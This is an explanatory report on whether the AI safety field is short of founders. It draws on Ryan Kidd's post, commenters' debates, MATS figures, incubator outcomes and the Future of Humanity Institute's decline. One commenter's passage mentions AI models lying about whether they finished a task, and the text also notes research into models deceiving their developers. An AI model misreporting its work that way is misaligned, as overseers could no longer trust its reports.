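Ryan Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025. The BlueDot Stories podcast interview *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* introduces Kidd as a quantum physicist who left academia and became co-executive director of MATS. Kidd declared an obvious conflict of interest, having founded an AI safety organization, and admitted that many of the claims had less support than they should.

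Kidd argues that good founders multiply what other people can do, because they recruit researchers, train them and give them somewhere to work. The number of people who want to do research is growing faster than the number who get to do it. Yet status, pay and temperament discourage people from founding organizations, and funders have held back the ones that do start. Kidd concludes that shortages of founders and training programmes are the main limits on the field's growth, and that the field should give founders more recognition and practical help.

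The founder's multiplier is clearest when the group would not otherwise exist. One commenter wrote that someone who joins an established organization adds only the difference between their work and that of the next-best candidate, while a founder may be responsible for every job in the new one. This overstates the founder's contribution if someone else was about to start a similar group, or if the new group's staff would have found other work in AI safety.

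Jeremy, the commenter who had accused MATS of moving its trainees onto easy problems, doubted the multiplier for the same reason, since a founder who directs many people can lead them all away from the work that matters. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors whom MATS had dropped, that a committee including experts in their field had advised on the decision, and that the disagreement was simply about which problems were useful. Jeremy questioned the value of the work even though they called MATS the best-run organization they had encountered.

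### Applications and jobs

In the original version of the post, Kidd wrote that mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and participant applications were growing faster than that, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of 1.25. A later version changes the figures to 2.2 for mentor applications and 1.8 for participant applications, but keeps 1.25 for working researchers.

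Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. If it grew 25% a year, it would become only about 6 times larger in that time.

These figures show that interest is growing faster than employment, but they don't explain why. A shortage of money or research supervisors would produce the same gap as a shortage of founders. The number of applications also depends on how well known a programme is, not just on how many suitable people there are, and one person may apply several times.

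The figures for mentors are harder to dismiss, because many accounts of hiring describe supervisors as the scarcest people in the field. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for its summer 2022 programme, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Some of the applicants it didn't accept could presumably supervise somebody. However, mentoring at MATS takes a few hours a week and gives mentors extra help with their own research. Far fewer people may be willing to leave a good job and supervise a team full-time, which is closer to what a founder has to do.

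### Status, pay and caution

Kidd says researchers in AI safety tend to have higher status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than founders do. The field also attracts sceptical, cautious people who like theory, while starting an organization suits people who enjoy taking risks and persuading others. Żurek similarly guesses that people who devote their careers to reducing risk may not want to take many risks themselves.

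Żurek adds that would-be founders need credibility before an incubator or funder will back them, and that they usually earn it as researchers. Good organizers who are not researchers may therefore drop out before anyone considers them. Another fieldbuilder who commented on Kidd's post knew several capable people who had left the community this way. The commenter wrote that the community expects builders to be committed enough to ignore low status, but welcomes researchers who simply find the work interesting.

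Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, disagreed about status, saying that founding an organization already brings plenty of it, at least once the organization seems to be making progress. Both descriptions may be accurate. If recognition comes only after an organization succeeds, it does little to help someone decide whether to leave a secure research job.

About 10% of former MATS participants have founded something, with little encouragement from Kidd beyond a short talk in each programme and an offer to chat. Kidd offers this as evidence that the obstacles are not very large. Most of these founders were probably interested beforehand, and "something" could be a small project that never employed anyone. Still, if one in ten graduates of a leading research programme starts something, the field is not obviously short of people willing to try.

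A commenter named Cleo thought that founders in AI safety should be cautious because their organizations can do harm well beyond their budgets. Investors can back many risky businesses because each can lose only the money they put in, and one great success can pay for all the failures. But if nine new AI safety groups each do one unit of good and a tenth does 20 units of harm, the ten together do more harm than good. Kidd replied that most new groups would struggle to do that much damage, since companies throughout the economy are already pushing AI forward. The exceptions Kidd named were a new company building advanced AI and an advocacy group that discredits the cause.

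### Growth and the quality of newcomers

Kidd traces the funders' worry about quality partly to an influential 2022 memo against building a mass movement. The leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without the same worry.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, rejected the comparison with AI companies because he thought their growth had been bad for the world. He also disagreed with Kidd's view that programmes and funders can admit whom they like and keep standards high by selecting carefully. Habryka argued that applicants learn what selectors reward and imitate it, which makes every way of judging people less reliable. Some of those turned away may then press for lower standards, he thought, though Kidd had felt little such pressure at MATS.

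Habryka found it obvious that the typical MATS participant had become worse over the last few programmes, and said that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd called that claim incorrect, and pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while participants' coding scores, job placements and ratings from mentors had all improved. Habryka answered that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons, and that ratings might have risen because newer mentors mostly wanted machine learning skill. Kidd agreed that this explanation of the ratings was basically right, but considered the change an improvement.

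So the two were largely judging participants by different qualities. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes said that the fourth had more very impressive people and more very incompetent ones, and that average quality had perhaps fallen slightly by the eighth. They added that a few participants in the eighth had hardly thought about the danger of human extinction, but most were very concerned about it.

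Another commenter argued that newcomers need time to learn a field from people who already know it. The table shows how quickly growth changes the balance between newcomers and experienced people, assuming nobody leaves.

| Yearly growth | Size after eight years | Share of people in their first year |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, Kidd's figure for researchers at work | 6 times | 20% |
| 33%, Kidd's lower target | 10 times | 25% |
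| 78%, Kidd's upper target | 100 times | 44% |
| 216%, Hobbhahn's preferred pace | 10,000 times | 68% |

Three experienced people could teach each newcomer at Kidd's lower target, but at Hobbhahn's pace two newcomers would share one experienced person, who would also be running the research. The objection is therefore weak against moderately faster growth but strong against the fastest plans. It applies more to founders than to other employers, because a new organization often begins with hardly anyone who has worked in the field for long.

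### Repeating existing work

New organizations may also duplicate existing ones. One commenter wrote that people who want to do standard interpretability research or test AI models can already join Goodfire or METR. Founders are most useful when they notice a problem that everyone else has missed, and they are unlikely to find one by asking funders and incubators what they want. The commenter feared that Kidd's advice to circulate pitches and apply for advertised grants would produce a fifth group that tests AI models.

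Kidd would welcome another group that tests AI models for safety. Only three or four such groups were of a decent size, and between them they had to examine large, constantly changing models for many kinds of danger. A new group could specialize in biological weapons, cyberattacks or the manipulation of people. Kidd also thought that showing a plan to others helps reveal gaps, and that many founders and funders keep long lists of projects they want somebody to start.

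Repeating research is less wasteful than the objection implies, because a second group can catch the first one's mistakes. But if most new groups do similar work, a founder adds much less than the multiplier argument assumes, and the case for founding these groups depends on whether existing ones could have hired the same people.

### Ventures that speed up AI

Habryka worried most that young people who heard a call for founders would start companies selling reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks AI developers use to train their models. A company might advertise an environment as making models more truthful when it mainly made them more capable. Habryka guessed, but was not confident, that this would make things worse.

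Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. Another commenter defended the better kinds of environment, arguing, for instance, that if models stopped lying about whether they had finished a task, a lie would become a much clearer warning sign. The commenter admitted that AI companies might then look more careful than they were.

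Efforts to recruit people can go wrong in a similar way. Between 2018 and 2020, one commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops. The person the workshops most clearly won over arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it, but within months took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The commenter thought the workshops had probably done some good overall, but concluded that people who influence many careers have little control over the results. Kidd estimated that about 2% of former MATS participants were making AI more capable at the leading companies, and that 22% worked on safety at companies of all kinds. Readers will judge the 22% figure differently depending on how much they value safety work inside AI companies.

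None of these commenters could say how often a new organization has done serious harm. Kidd's count suggests that such harm was uncommon up to 2025, but the count covers only one kind of harm. A few bad ventures could also still outweigh many harmless ones.

### Working without customers

Habryka thinks founders in AI safety need to understand their field better than founders of ordinary start-ups do, mainly because they have to judge for themselves whether their work is useful. Someone who sells accounting software finds out within months whether customers will renew, but a nonprofit that studies how AI models might deceive their developers can publish papers for years without learning whether anyone is safer. Its founder needs to choose problems worth solving and recognize when the work has stopped being useful, even while funding continues.

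Another commenter said that founders do get feedback, but from funders, AI companies and other people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that someone whose main ambition is to lead a large organization will probably end up doing whatever these groups approve of. The commenter had more faith in researchers who reluctantly become founders because they see work that needs doing and can't do it all themselves. Kidd shared the worry about fashionable ideas, and said that MATS deliberately chooses some mentors with unusual views and requires people to declare conflicts of interest.

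Selling a product is another possible remedy. *AI safety needs startups* calls revenue a reality check, because people who don't buy a product may not think it is worth the price. In a 2026 conversation with Habryka, Austin Chen of Manifund gave this as a reason for preferring companies to nonprofits in a new incubator for software projects. Companies have to provide something that somebody values, whereas many research and community-building nonprofits don't have to.

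Customers can correct some mistakes, such as building a tool that nobody uses. But they pay for what benefits them, which may be very different from what reduces severe risks to everyone. In the same conversation, Chen suggested that career advisers could charge employers for each person they place. Habryka replied that this would give the advisers a conflict of interest, since the most useful job for a candidate might not be the one that pays the advisers most. A company that sells safety tools to AI developers has a similar conflict. Another commenter on Kidd's post also thought it very difficult to find ideas that both attract investors and make AI safer, so this route is open to only some founders.

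### What does the founder of a research group need?

Nanda generally recommends working in AI safety before founding anything. Junior researchers can rely on a mentor's judgement, while founders must constantly make hard decisions and may not find out for a long time that they were wrong. Even groups that follow an established line of research need this judgement, and Nanda thought most attempts to found interpretability organizations were doomed. Nanda struggled to name a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

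Kidd replied that people learn to found organizations the way they learn research, mostly by doing it. When Kidd first invited Nanda to mentor, Nanda had written relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience, but went on to become one of the most influential mentors in the field. The example supports giving promising people an early chance. But mentoring two or three people is much less risky than founding an organization, and MATS was there to help.

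They disagreed less than this suggests. Kidd accepts that strong researchers should found research organizations, and observes that many successful founders, including those of METR, Redwood and Apollo, do a good deal of research themselves. A leader of Redwood argued in the comments that such organizations produce research, so their leaders need to understand it, just as the head of a rocket company should know about rockets. The same leader admitted to spending more time on original research than was best for Redwood, partly because the community admires it.

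Kidd disagrees with Nanda mainly about other organizations, such as training programmes and advocacy groups, which Kidd thinks people can found without research skill. Another commenter objected that an advocate still has to know what to advocate and why. Kidd conceded that people with previous fieldbuilding experience had founded or expanded the best training programmes, but thought that doing so might require surprisingly little experience.

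Experience in AI safety does not teach people to run an organization. Żurek doubts that many great researchers are also great leaders, since managing people and setting strategy require different skills from research. Habryka told Chen that almost everyone running an AI safety organization seemed to be improvising. Silicon Valley companies have decades of advice to draw on about rapid hiring or serious conflicts between employees. Habryka knew perhaps five other chief executives, and wanted access to people who had seen such problems many times. If Habryka is right, even the field's successful founders lack knowledge that experienced business people could provide.

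Founders of research groups need to judge research and understand what would reduce the risks from AI. They also need to hire, manage, raise money and cope with uncertainty. Business founders need most of these latter abilities too, but they can rely on customers to expose some bad judgements about the product.

### Pairing a researcher with an operator

Two people can supply these abilities between them. One commenter on Kidd's post thought that research skill and skill at building organizations were fairly unrelated, and that the field made too little use of teams that combine them. Kidd agreed that such teams were a good way to start many organizations.

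A calculation with invented numbers shows how much pairing founders with different abilities could help. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 can choose and lead good research, 50 can build an organization, and the two abilities are unrelated. About 5 people would have both, so solo founders could start 5 organizations. Another 95 would have only the research ability and 45 only the organizing ability, enough for 45 pairs and a total of 50 organizations. Most possible partners will never meet or won't want to work together, but even if only 9 of the 45 pairs form, there will be 14 organizations instead of 5.

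Apollo was roughly this kind of partnership, between a researcher who had never led an organization and an operator from outside the field. When a commenter asked whether it had begun with anyone experienced, another commenter pointed to Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, who joined shortly after it started. A third looked up Akin's career and found no earlier work in AI safety. Apollo later became one of the larger new research groups, so such partnerships can evidently succeed, though one example is weak evidence of how often they do.

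Pairing a researcher with an operator helps less when the missing ability is research judgement. An excellent operator can take over the accounts and hiring, but can't tell whether the group is studying the wrong question. The researcher must also be willing to leave other work, and Hobbhahn noted in 2023 that AI companies usually hire the people with the most experience leading research. These companies offer high salaries, strong colleagues and plenty of computing power, which most new nonprofits can't match. If such researchers are scarcer than operators, recruiting more operators will lead to few new research groups, though it may help existing ones.

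The partners also have to agree on who decides. If the researcher wants to spend another year on an uncertain project and the operator wants results to show funders, dividing the work will not settle the disagreement. Hobbhahn advised that a group of two to five people first work together for half a year with independent funding, and disband without hard feelings if they work badly together or find no good research plan.

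### What nobody has counted

Żurek looked for data in April 2026 and found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. Nobody seems to know how many organizations start each year, how many survive or how many do useful work. Żurek guessed that at most a few dozen start each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful have much effect. McAleese's list has about 11 new technical groups a year, which fits the first guess once non-technical groups and early failures are added.

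Żurek could not find out what makes a founder promising, or whether incubators struggle to attract good founders or have more than they can support. It is also unclear how non-researchers come to lead nonprofits. Żurek guessed that the field could use more founders, but thought it equally possible that it had enough and that they lacked support.

Recent impressions are just as hard to interpret. By 2026, Habryka had advised about two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the area where they wanted to help others. Chen often met undergraduates who had heard that a lot of money was coming and wanted to help distribute it. Chen wished they would start useful projects instead. Neither account describes a lack of would-be founders, so the shortage, if there is one, is of people who can choose a worthwhile project and carry it out.

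Incubators and funders could test whether founders are scarce by publishing how many applicants met their standard and how many they supported. Suppose an incubator receives 200 applications for ten places. If 40 applicants meet its standard, it needs more places or more money. If only six do, and it leaves four places empty, founders are scarce by that standard. To learn whether the standard was right, the incubator would then have to track what some of the rejected applicants built without its help.

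## What have incubators and training programmes produced?

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that ran its pilot programme in the winter of 2024/25, has the most detailed public record of any AI safety incubator. It received over 200 applications and reports that it incubated eleven organizations, or one for about every 18 applications. That ratio doesn't show whether good founders were scarce, because Catalyze Impact did not report how many applicants met its standard but were not accepted.

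### From application to first grant

Catalyze Impact wanted its programme to resemble that of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for charities in areas such as global health and animal welfare. In the summer of 2024, it invited three kinds of applicants: people with technical research or engineering experience, people with operational skills such as finance or law, and all-rounders with some of both. Even applicants with operational skills needed roughly the knowledge of AI safety taught in one of BlueDot's introductory courses. Applicants also needed a plan for a research organization or a willingness to work on someone else's.

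In its 2023 funding proposal, Catalyze Impact planned to show the most promising research plans to a panel of experts with differing views. Among the risks, it saw a medium chance of finding fewer than seven suitable technical people with a promising plan, but only a low chance of finding fewer than seven suitable entrepreneurs. Catalyze therefore expected researchers who could lead an organization to be harder to find than people who could help them run it, though it required only about two years of project management experience from the second group.

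The first phase took place online in November and December. Participants tried out possible co-founders by working with them on short projects, which also improved their research plans. At the end, each pair decided whether to continue together, and Catalyze decided whether to admit them to the next phase. Those admitted spent January in London building their organizations, with advice from mentors and a stipend if they asked for one.

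They could then pitch to funders. Catalyze Impact had assembled a network of donors for nonprofits and another of investors for companies. Members had to be able to give at least $15,000 a year or invest at least $20,000, but did not have to fund anything. Donors would see three to six proposals in a round and could leave the choice to a specialist. Catalyze thought $50,000 to $300,000 was enough to launch an organization. A founder who applied in September could pitch in early February.

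### What became of the eleven

The eleven organizations had very different plans. According to Catalyze Impact's introduction to them, Wiser Human and Luthien work on AI control, and TamperSec makes a secure box that detects tampering with AI hardware. Netholabs records the brains of mice to build computer models of them, and More Light protects people who report wrongdoing at AI companies. At least seven of the eleven listed a single founder, although the first phase was mainly for finding a partner.

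Two of those founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, wanted AI agents to carry out safety research, and they merged their projects to form Coordinal Research. *Coordinal: A Postmortem* (Mehta, 2026) reports that months of work on grant applications brought in no money. A funder who had turned both founders down at the Catalyze pitch met Mehta again through a shared office and reconsidered, and Coordinal raised $125,000. The founders split up in October 2025. Mehta found another partner in November, but that partnership ended in late January.

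Mehta then spent about $30,000 on computing and roughly tripled the system's score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. But a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it, and newer AI models soon matched the scores. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and Mehta wound the organization down.

Mehta had been doing three jobs, according to the post-mortem: running the organization, doing the research engineering and building the cloud systems. The rejected budget would have paid for a half-time chief operating officer, three engineers or researchers, and the equivalent of two full-time contractors. An operator might have saved Mehta a good deal of time, but is less likely to have changed the funder's decision, which concerned research.

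Luthien lasted about as long. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, wanted to turn Redwood's research on AI control into software that companies could use. Dhyani's *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use* lists a $150,000 seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and smaller gifts from individuals. In early 2026, Luthien announced that it would become a company (*Luthien is transitioning to a public benefit corporation*, 2026). It complained that grants came too slowly, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible.

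By the end of August, Dhyani had written a post-mortem of Luthien and moved on to a new research project, leaving behind a free software tool. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* says the new project began with about $30,000 left over from Luthien. Donors have since given it about $205,000 through Manifund, according to the transactions on Dhyani's profile there.

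Dhyani's second project supports Hobbhahn's view that people from a failed group can take their skills elsewhere. Mehta's experience is more mixed. METR turned Mehta down after a work trial, and Mehta then did contract work. Mehta also lists many new skills, including incorporating a company and ending two partnerships on good terms.

Three of the original eleven projects had therefore ended by the summer of 2026, two of them after merging. Catalyze has kept adding organizations. A March 2026 copy of its website, Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, puts the total at about 15 and reports that most had raised six or seven figures. The total includes organizations that have closed, so we can't tell from it how the other eight pilot projects are doing.

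### The targets Catalyze set itself

Catalyze's 2023 proposal is unusually useful because it contains numerical targets. The table compares some of those targets with what Catalyze and its founders have reported since.

| Target | Reported result |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of organizations raise over $1 million each within a year | Most of about 15 raised six or seven figures, over an unstated period |
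| Three in five participants find a co-founder and still work with them four months after the programme | Nine of the 14 founders named for ten of the organizations had a partner, counting Mehta and Thibodeau |
| Good safety research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | Not due until early 2027 |
| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | 85% rated their time in the London phase at least three times as valuable as the alternative |

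To meet the first target, four of the eleven organizations would each have had to raise over $1 million by early 2026. "Six or seven figures" means anything from $100,000 to almost $10 million, so the majority Catalyze describes could include one organization that raised over $1 million, or eight. In its closing report on the pilot, Catalyze picked out three promising organizations, two of which have since closed. Luthien had received nearly $190,000 from the seed funders, Coordinal $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000.

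The co-founder figure is probably less impressive than it looks. Some partners may have known each other before the programme, and the list leaves out participants who started nothing.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Catalyze, because it had asked for $635,000 to host 20 people, or almost $32,000 each. By spring 2024 it had raised about $130,000 and planned a smaller programme. Ryan Kidd, who gave Catalyze $15,000 in 2023 and advised it without pay, had recommended starting small. He worried that the field might not yet have enough experienced researchers to produce many viable research organizations.

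### Would they have started anyway?

Participants in the pilot estimated that it had sped up their progress by about 11 months on average. Even if that is right, it's a smaller effect than creating eleven organizations. If 15 founders each start 11 months sooner, the field gains about 14 years of founders' work, minus whatever useful work they would have done in the meantime. Participants also had to guess how long they would have taken alone, and people who have just enjoyed a programme may overestimate how much it helped.

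Catalyze's effect evidently varied. TamperSec would presumably exist without it, because its founder had been working on the company full-time since September 2024, before the programme began, and had support from three other organizations. Mehta told Catalyze that Coordinal would not exist without it, and credited the programme with co-founder matching, mentoring and contacts. Dhyani had no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit when the programme began, and had over a year's funding within three months of finishing it.

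Programmes also count some of the same successes. Dhyani, Mehta and Thibodeau had all been through MATS before they joined Catalyze, so Luthien and Coordinal could appear both among Catalyze's eleven and in Kidd's estimate that 10% of former MATS participants have founded something. Luthien also went through the accelerator Seldon Lab, so adding up the programmes' totals could count it three times.

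The programmes may each have contributed something despite this overlap. Kidd wrote in 2023 that most MATS participants had no experience of starting anything and knew few possible co-founders, and an incubator tries to provide both the experience and the contacts. But a funder that gives each programme full credit for Luthien will overestimate all of them.

### Evidence from charities and start-ups

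Charity Entrepreneurship has a longer record than any AI safety incubator, and its figures come closer to measuring results. In four years, it launched 23 charities that had reached over 10 million people and 120 million animals. "Reached" can mean anything from a radio message to a saved life, so these figures don't show how much good the charities did, but they count work on the problem, unlike the amount of money a founder has raised.

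Like Catalyze, Charity Entrepreneurship pairs founders whose skills complement each other, helps them write a proposal, and presents it to donors. The donors give up to $200,000 per project. In one round, its four new charities raised $696,000, an average of $174,000 each.

The main difference is that Charity Entrepreneurship chooses the ideas itself, researching possible charities before it looks for people to run them. Ambitious Impact, which runs the programme, decided to accept only people without their own idea for a global health charity into its September 2026 group. One of the four charities that shared the $696,000 trains nurses to help mothers keep small newborns warm against their skin. Over 20 randomized trials support the practices it teaches, so its founders mostly have to deliver them well.

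Founders in AI safety rarely have an idea with that much evidence behind it. Catalyze asked applicants to bring research plans and had to judge their quality. An operator who would do well at Charity Entrepreneurship might therefore struggle at Catalyze without a partner who can choose a research problem. The nonprofit Atlas Computing is closer to Charity Entrepreneurship's model. It identifies problems that nobody is responsible for, drafts milestones, finds early funders and then recruits an expert to take over.

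Business incubators have been studied using comparison groups. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, gave new companies money and shared office space, and gave some of them training too. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) compared companies that scored just above and just below the cut-offs for selection. Such companies should be very similar, so any later difference between them probably comes from the programme. The paper found no evidence that money and office space alone improved performance, but companies that also received training did significantly better.

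That result gives some support to programmes that offer more than funding. It may not apply as well to AI safety, where advisers have less experience to pass on and founders have no sales figures to judge whether the advice worked.

Catalyze could run a similar comparison by following the applicants it narrowly rejected, but the numbers would be small. If six of eleven incubated organizations and three of eleven narrowly rejected ones were doing useful research two years later, chance could easily explain the difference. A reliable comparison would need several incubators to combine their records over a few years, and experts to grade the research without knowing which groups had been through a programme.

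### Other routes to a new organization

The LessWrong directory *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship* lists about a dozen incubators, accelerators and residencies for founders, but does not report their results. The Constellation Incubator accepts young organizations and people who do not yet have an idea. Graduates of BlueDot's course on AGI strategy can apply for funding or for a place at an incubation week.

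Halcyon Futures works more like an investor. It makes grants, invests in companies and helps start new projects. Its chief executive, Mike McCormick, was previously a partner at a venture capital firm that managed more than $1 billion. Halcyon also guides a group of fellows at MATS, who can spend the programme turning their own rough idea into a product or an organization.

Some of the fellows in Halcyon's group do recruitment instead. They need at least five years' experience in work such as executive search or HR, and they match thousands of people in Halcyon's database with the companies it has funded. This could help employers who don't know where to look for experienced people outside the field. The group also makes MATS a small source of recruiters.

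Other programmes mainly help people build companies, which can pull founders away from safety. Seldon Lab required Luthien to become a company before joining its January to April 2026 group in San Francisco. Mehta and Thibodeau joined another accelerator, 50/50, which had a stream for AI safety. According to Mehta, everyone in the stream learned that getting strong funding meant giving up much of their safety vision, because investors mostly wanted security software. According to LessWrong's directory, many start-ups from def/acc, a defensive technology programme at the company builder Entrepreneur First, probably won't increase extreme risks but may not reduce them either.

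New programmes keep appearing. In late November 2026 a group called AI Safety Founders won funding for a two-week programme in San Francisco that it had not yet designed. After two days it had five sign-ups, three of them spam. Within five days it had filled 30 places and turned away some strong candidates (keesbrinkmans, 2026, *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*). At least in San Francisco, willing founders do not seem hard to find, although the organizers had only days to judge them.

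Incubators also need organizers. In autumn 2025 Catalyze advertised for someone to run its programmes and someone to find founders, each of whom would have been its second or third employee. It planned to run several programmes a year from 2026, but by March it was concentrating on one-to-one support. Talos Network, which trains people for European AI policy, wanted to hire a programme lead to build an incubator for policy organizations. If programme managers are as scarce as employers report, incubators have to compete for them with the organizations they are trying to create.

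### Fiscal sponsors and small first grants

Some new groups leave much of their administration to a fiscal sponsor, as FAR.AI did at first. Ashgro and Rethink Priorities offer this service. *Founder Toolkit* also lists Beacon and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which mainly helps groups at universities. Anchor Research, one of the eleven Catalyze organizations, had a fiscal sponsor in the United States.

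A sponsor might have spared Coordinal much of its administrative work. Mehta had to register a company, set up payroll, file state and federal taxes, and draw up ownership agreements. Mehta now thinks it might have been better to have no organization, only independent funding and a loose affiliation with an existing one.

Sponsorship can also reduce the number of operations staff the field needs. Suppose 20 small groups each have ten hours of financial and legal work a week. If the founders did this work themselves, it would take 200 hours of their time a week in total. Five full-time specialists at a sponsor could do it instead, probably faster and with fewer mistakes.

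The cost advantage of using a fiscal sponsor shrinks as a group grows. A sponsor that keeps 5% of a project's money would charge $7,500 on a $150,000 grant, far less than the cost of an employee. On a $5 million budget it would charge $250,000, the top of the salary range FAR.AI offered its chief operating officer. The group also still has to choose its research, manage its staff and write its grant applications.

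Small first grants also lower the cost of founding by paying people to test whether an idea works before a funder commits millions. Mehta argues that such grants can do harm. More than half of Coordinal's $125,000 went on computing and contractors. If $60,000 was left, two founders could have paid themselves $5,000 a month each for six months, in one of the most expensive regions in the United States. Mehta concludes that a grant too small for the work may keep founders trying without letting them succeed, and that founders need at least six to twelve months without having to think about fundraising.

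This is convincing for projects that need a lot of computing or several engineers, but less so for a conference, a training course or a first study. Dhyani's Separatrix, for instance, aims to pay each of its two researchers at least $80,000 a year, and salaries make up over 90% of its costs. A funder could give an expensive project enough money for one decisive experiment and agree in advance what result would qualify it for the next grant. Mehta regrets not running the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier, before building the platform.

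### The Generator Residency and its first results

Incubators mostly help people who want to lead something of their own. The main new programme for other organizers was the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation scheduled for 15 June to 28 August 2026 in Berkeley. Residents received $6,000 a month, housing and a project budget. They were to spend the first few weeks learning about the field and pitching projects, then carry one out, with advice from people at organizations such as Redwood, METR and FAR.AI. Some could continue for another three months.

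The suggested projects resembled the jobs that employers say they struggle to fill. A resident might run a conference, design a fellowship for communicators, or set up work tests and a system for finding candidates at two or three small organizations. The resident would finish with work to show an employer.

According to cleverhack's map, two training programmes had come out of the residency by early November, ten weeks after it ended. That is a quick start for a residency with 15 to 30 places. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into policy. Both bring experienced people into AI safety from other careers, but neither specifically trains managers or operations staff.

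Kairos and Constellation hoped to place more than half of the residents who wanted jobs in full-time posts within 12 months, so the full result won't be known until the end of August 2027. If 20 residents were looking for work, meeting the goal would take at least 11 hires. Topaz estimates that Pathfinder and Astra previously led to field-building jobs for five to ten people a year, so 11 would be an increase. But some residents might have found jobs without the programme, and 11 hires would fill only a small share of the openings if several organizations doubled in size.

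The residency is also unlikely to fill many senior posts soon, because Kairos and Constellation designed it for ambitious people early in their careers. Three months is long enough for residents to show that they can run a workshop or a hiring round, but their next jobs will have to give them the experience that senior posts require.

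## Which organizations grew or stalled, and was management the reason?

A few AI safety organizations have published enough about their past to show whether a lack of managers or operations staff held them back. Three tests help separate this cause from others. The first is whether the organization had money and suitable applicants at the time. If it lacked either, a better manager could not have added many researchers.

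The second test is whether the organization's own leaders said that management or administration limited its growth. Leaders know the facts best, but they find it easier to blame a funder or a university than themselves. A leader who admits to managing badly is therefore more convincing than one who complains about another institution's administration.

The third is whether growth changed after a manager or head of operations arrived or left. This would be the best evidence, although the timing can be misleading. Suppose a group wins a $5 million grant in January, hires a head of operations in March and adds six researchers by December. The grant may have led to both the operations hire and the new researchers. A head of operations may also leave because the organization is already shrinking.

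### An institute that could not spend its grant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, and AI safety became one of its main subjects after 2010. In its early years, FHI was short of money and had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg, one of the three, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that they sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills.

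Money became much easier to find after Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic. But much of the second grant went unspent. Sandberg explains that the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI's hiring altogether. If half the grant was left, that money could have paid 20 researchers £100,000 a year for more than three years.

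FHI also had plenty of applicants, though its staff often found them too narrowly specialized. In 2018, it started a two-year programme to train promising young researchers itself. University rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy, or anyone without a conventional academic background.

The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. A hiring freeze is especially damaging when staff are on short contracts. FHI typically hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. At that rate, an institute of 40 that hired nobody would have about 12 people left after one round of contracts. FHI's actual decline didn't follow this calculation exactly, because some senior staff stayed for many years and the faculty sometimes allowed exceptions.

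By June 2022, FHI was back to its 2017 size, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's account based on interviews with former staff. Some of the jobs had moved with FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance. That team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

The faculty's administration also hindered specific projects. In 2020, the researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept the grant and hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. On another occasion, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails, more than 15 hours of work at three minutes each, before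 they could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved.

A shortage of good operations staff does not explain FHI's decline. Tanya Singh held several senior operations roles there from 2017 to June 2022 and sometimes worked 22 hours a day. The institute grew to about 40 people and then shrank to its earlier size during those five years, so her arrival or departure cannot account for the change. When she left, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of the hours. This probably made the last two years harder, but most of the staff had already gone. Another operations manager as capable as Singh could have handled more correspondence but had no power to end the freeze.

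A different kind of manager might have prevented it. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the faculty and partly failed to replace its informal structure as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the training programme, resigned in 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Senior staff later discussed appointing a chief executive to run FHI while Bostrom directed its research, but they never appointed one.

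People disagree about how much of the conflict was FHI's fault. The former staff Ough interviewed believed the faculty had designed the restrictions to stifle the institute. The university answered detailed questions with a general statement about reviewing its research structures. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute's uncooperativeness repeatedly did it serious harm.

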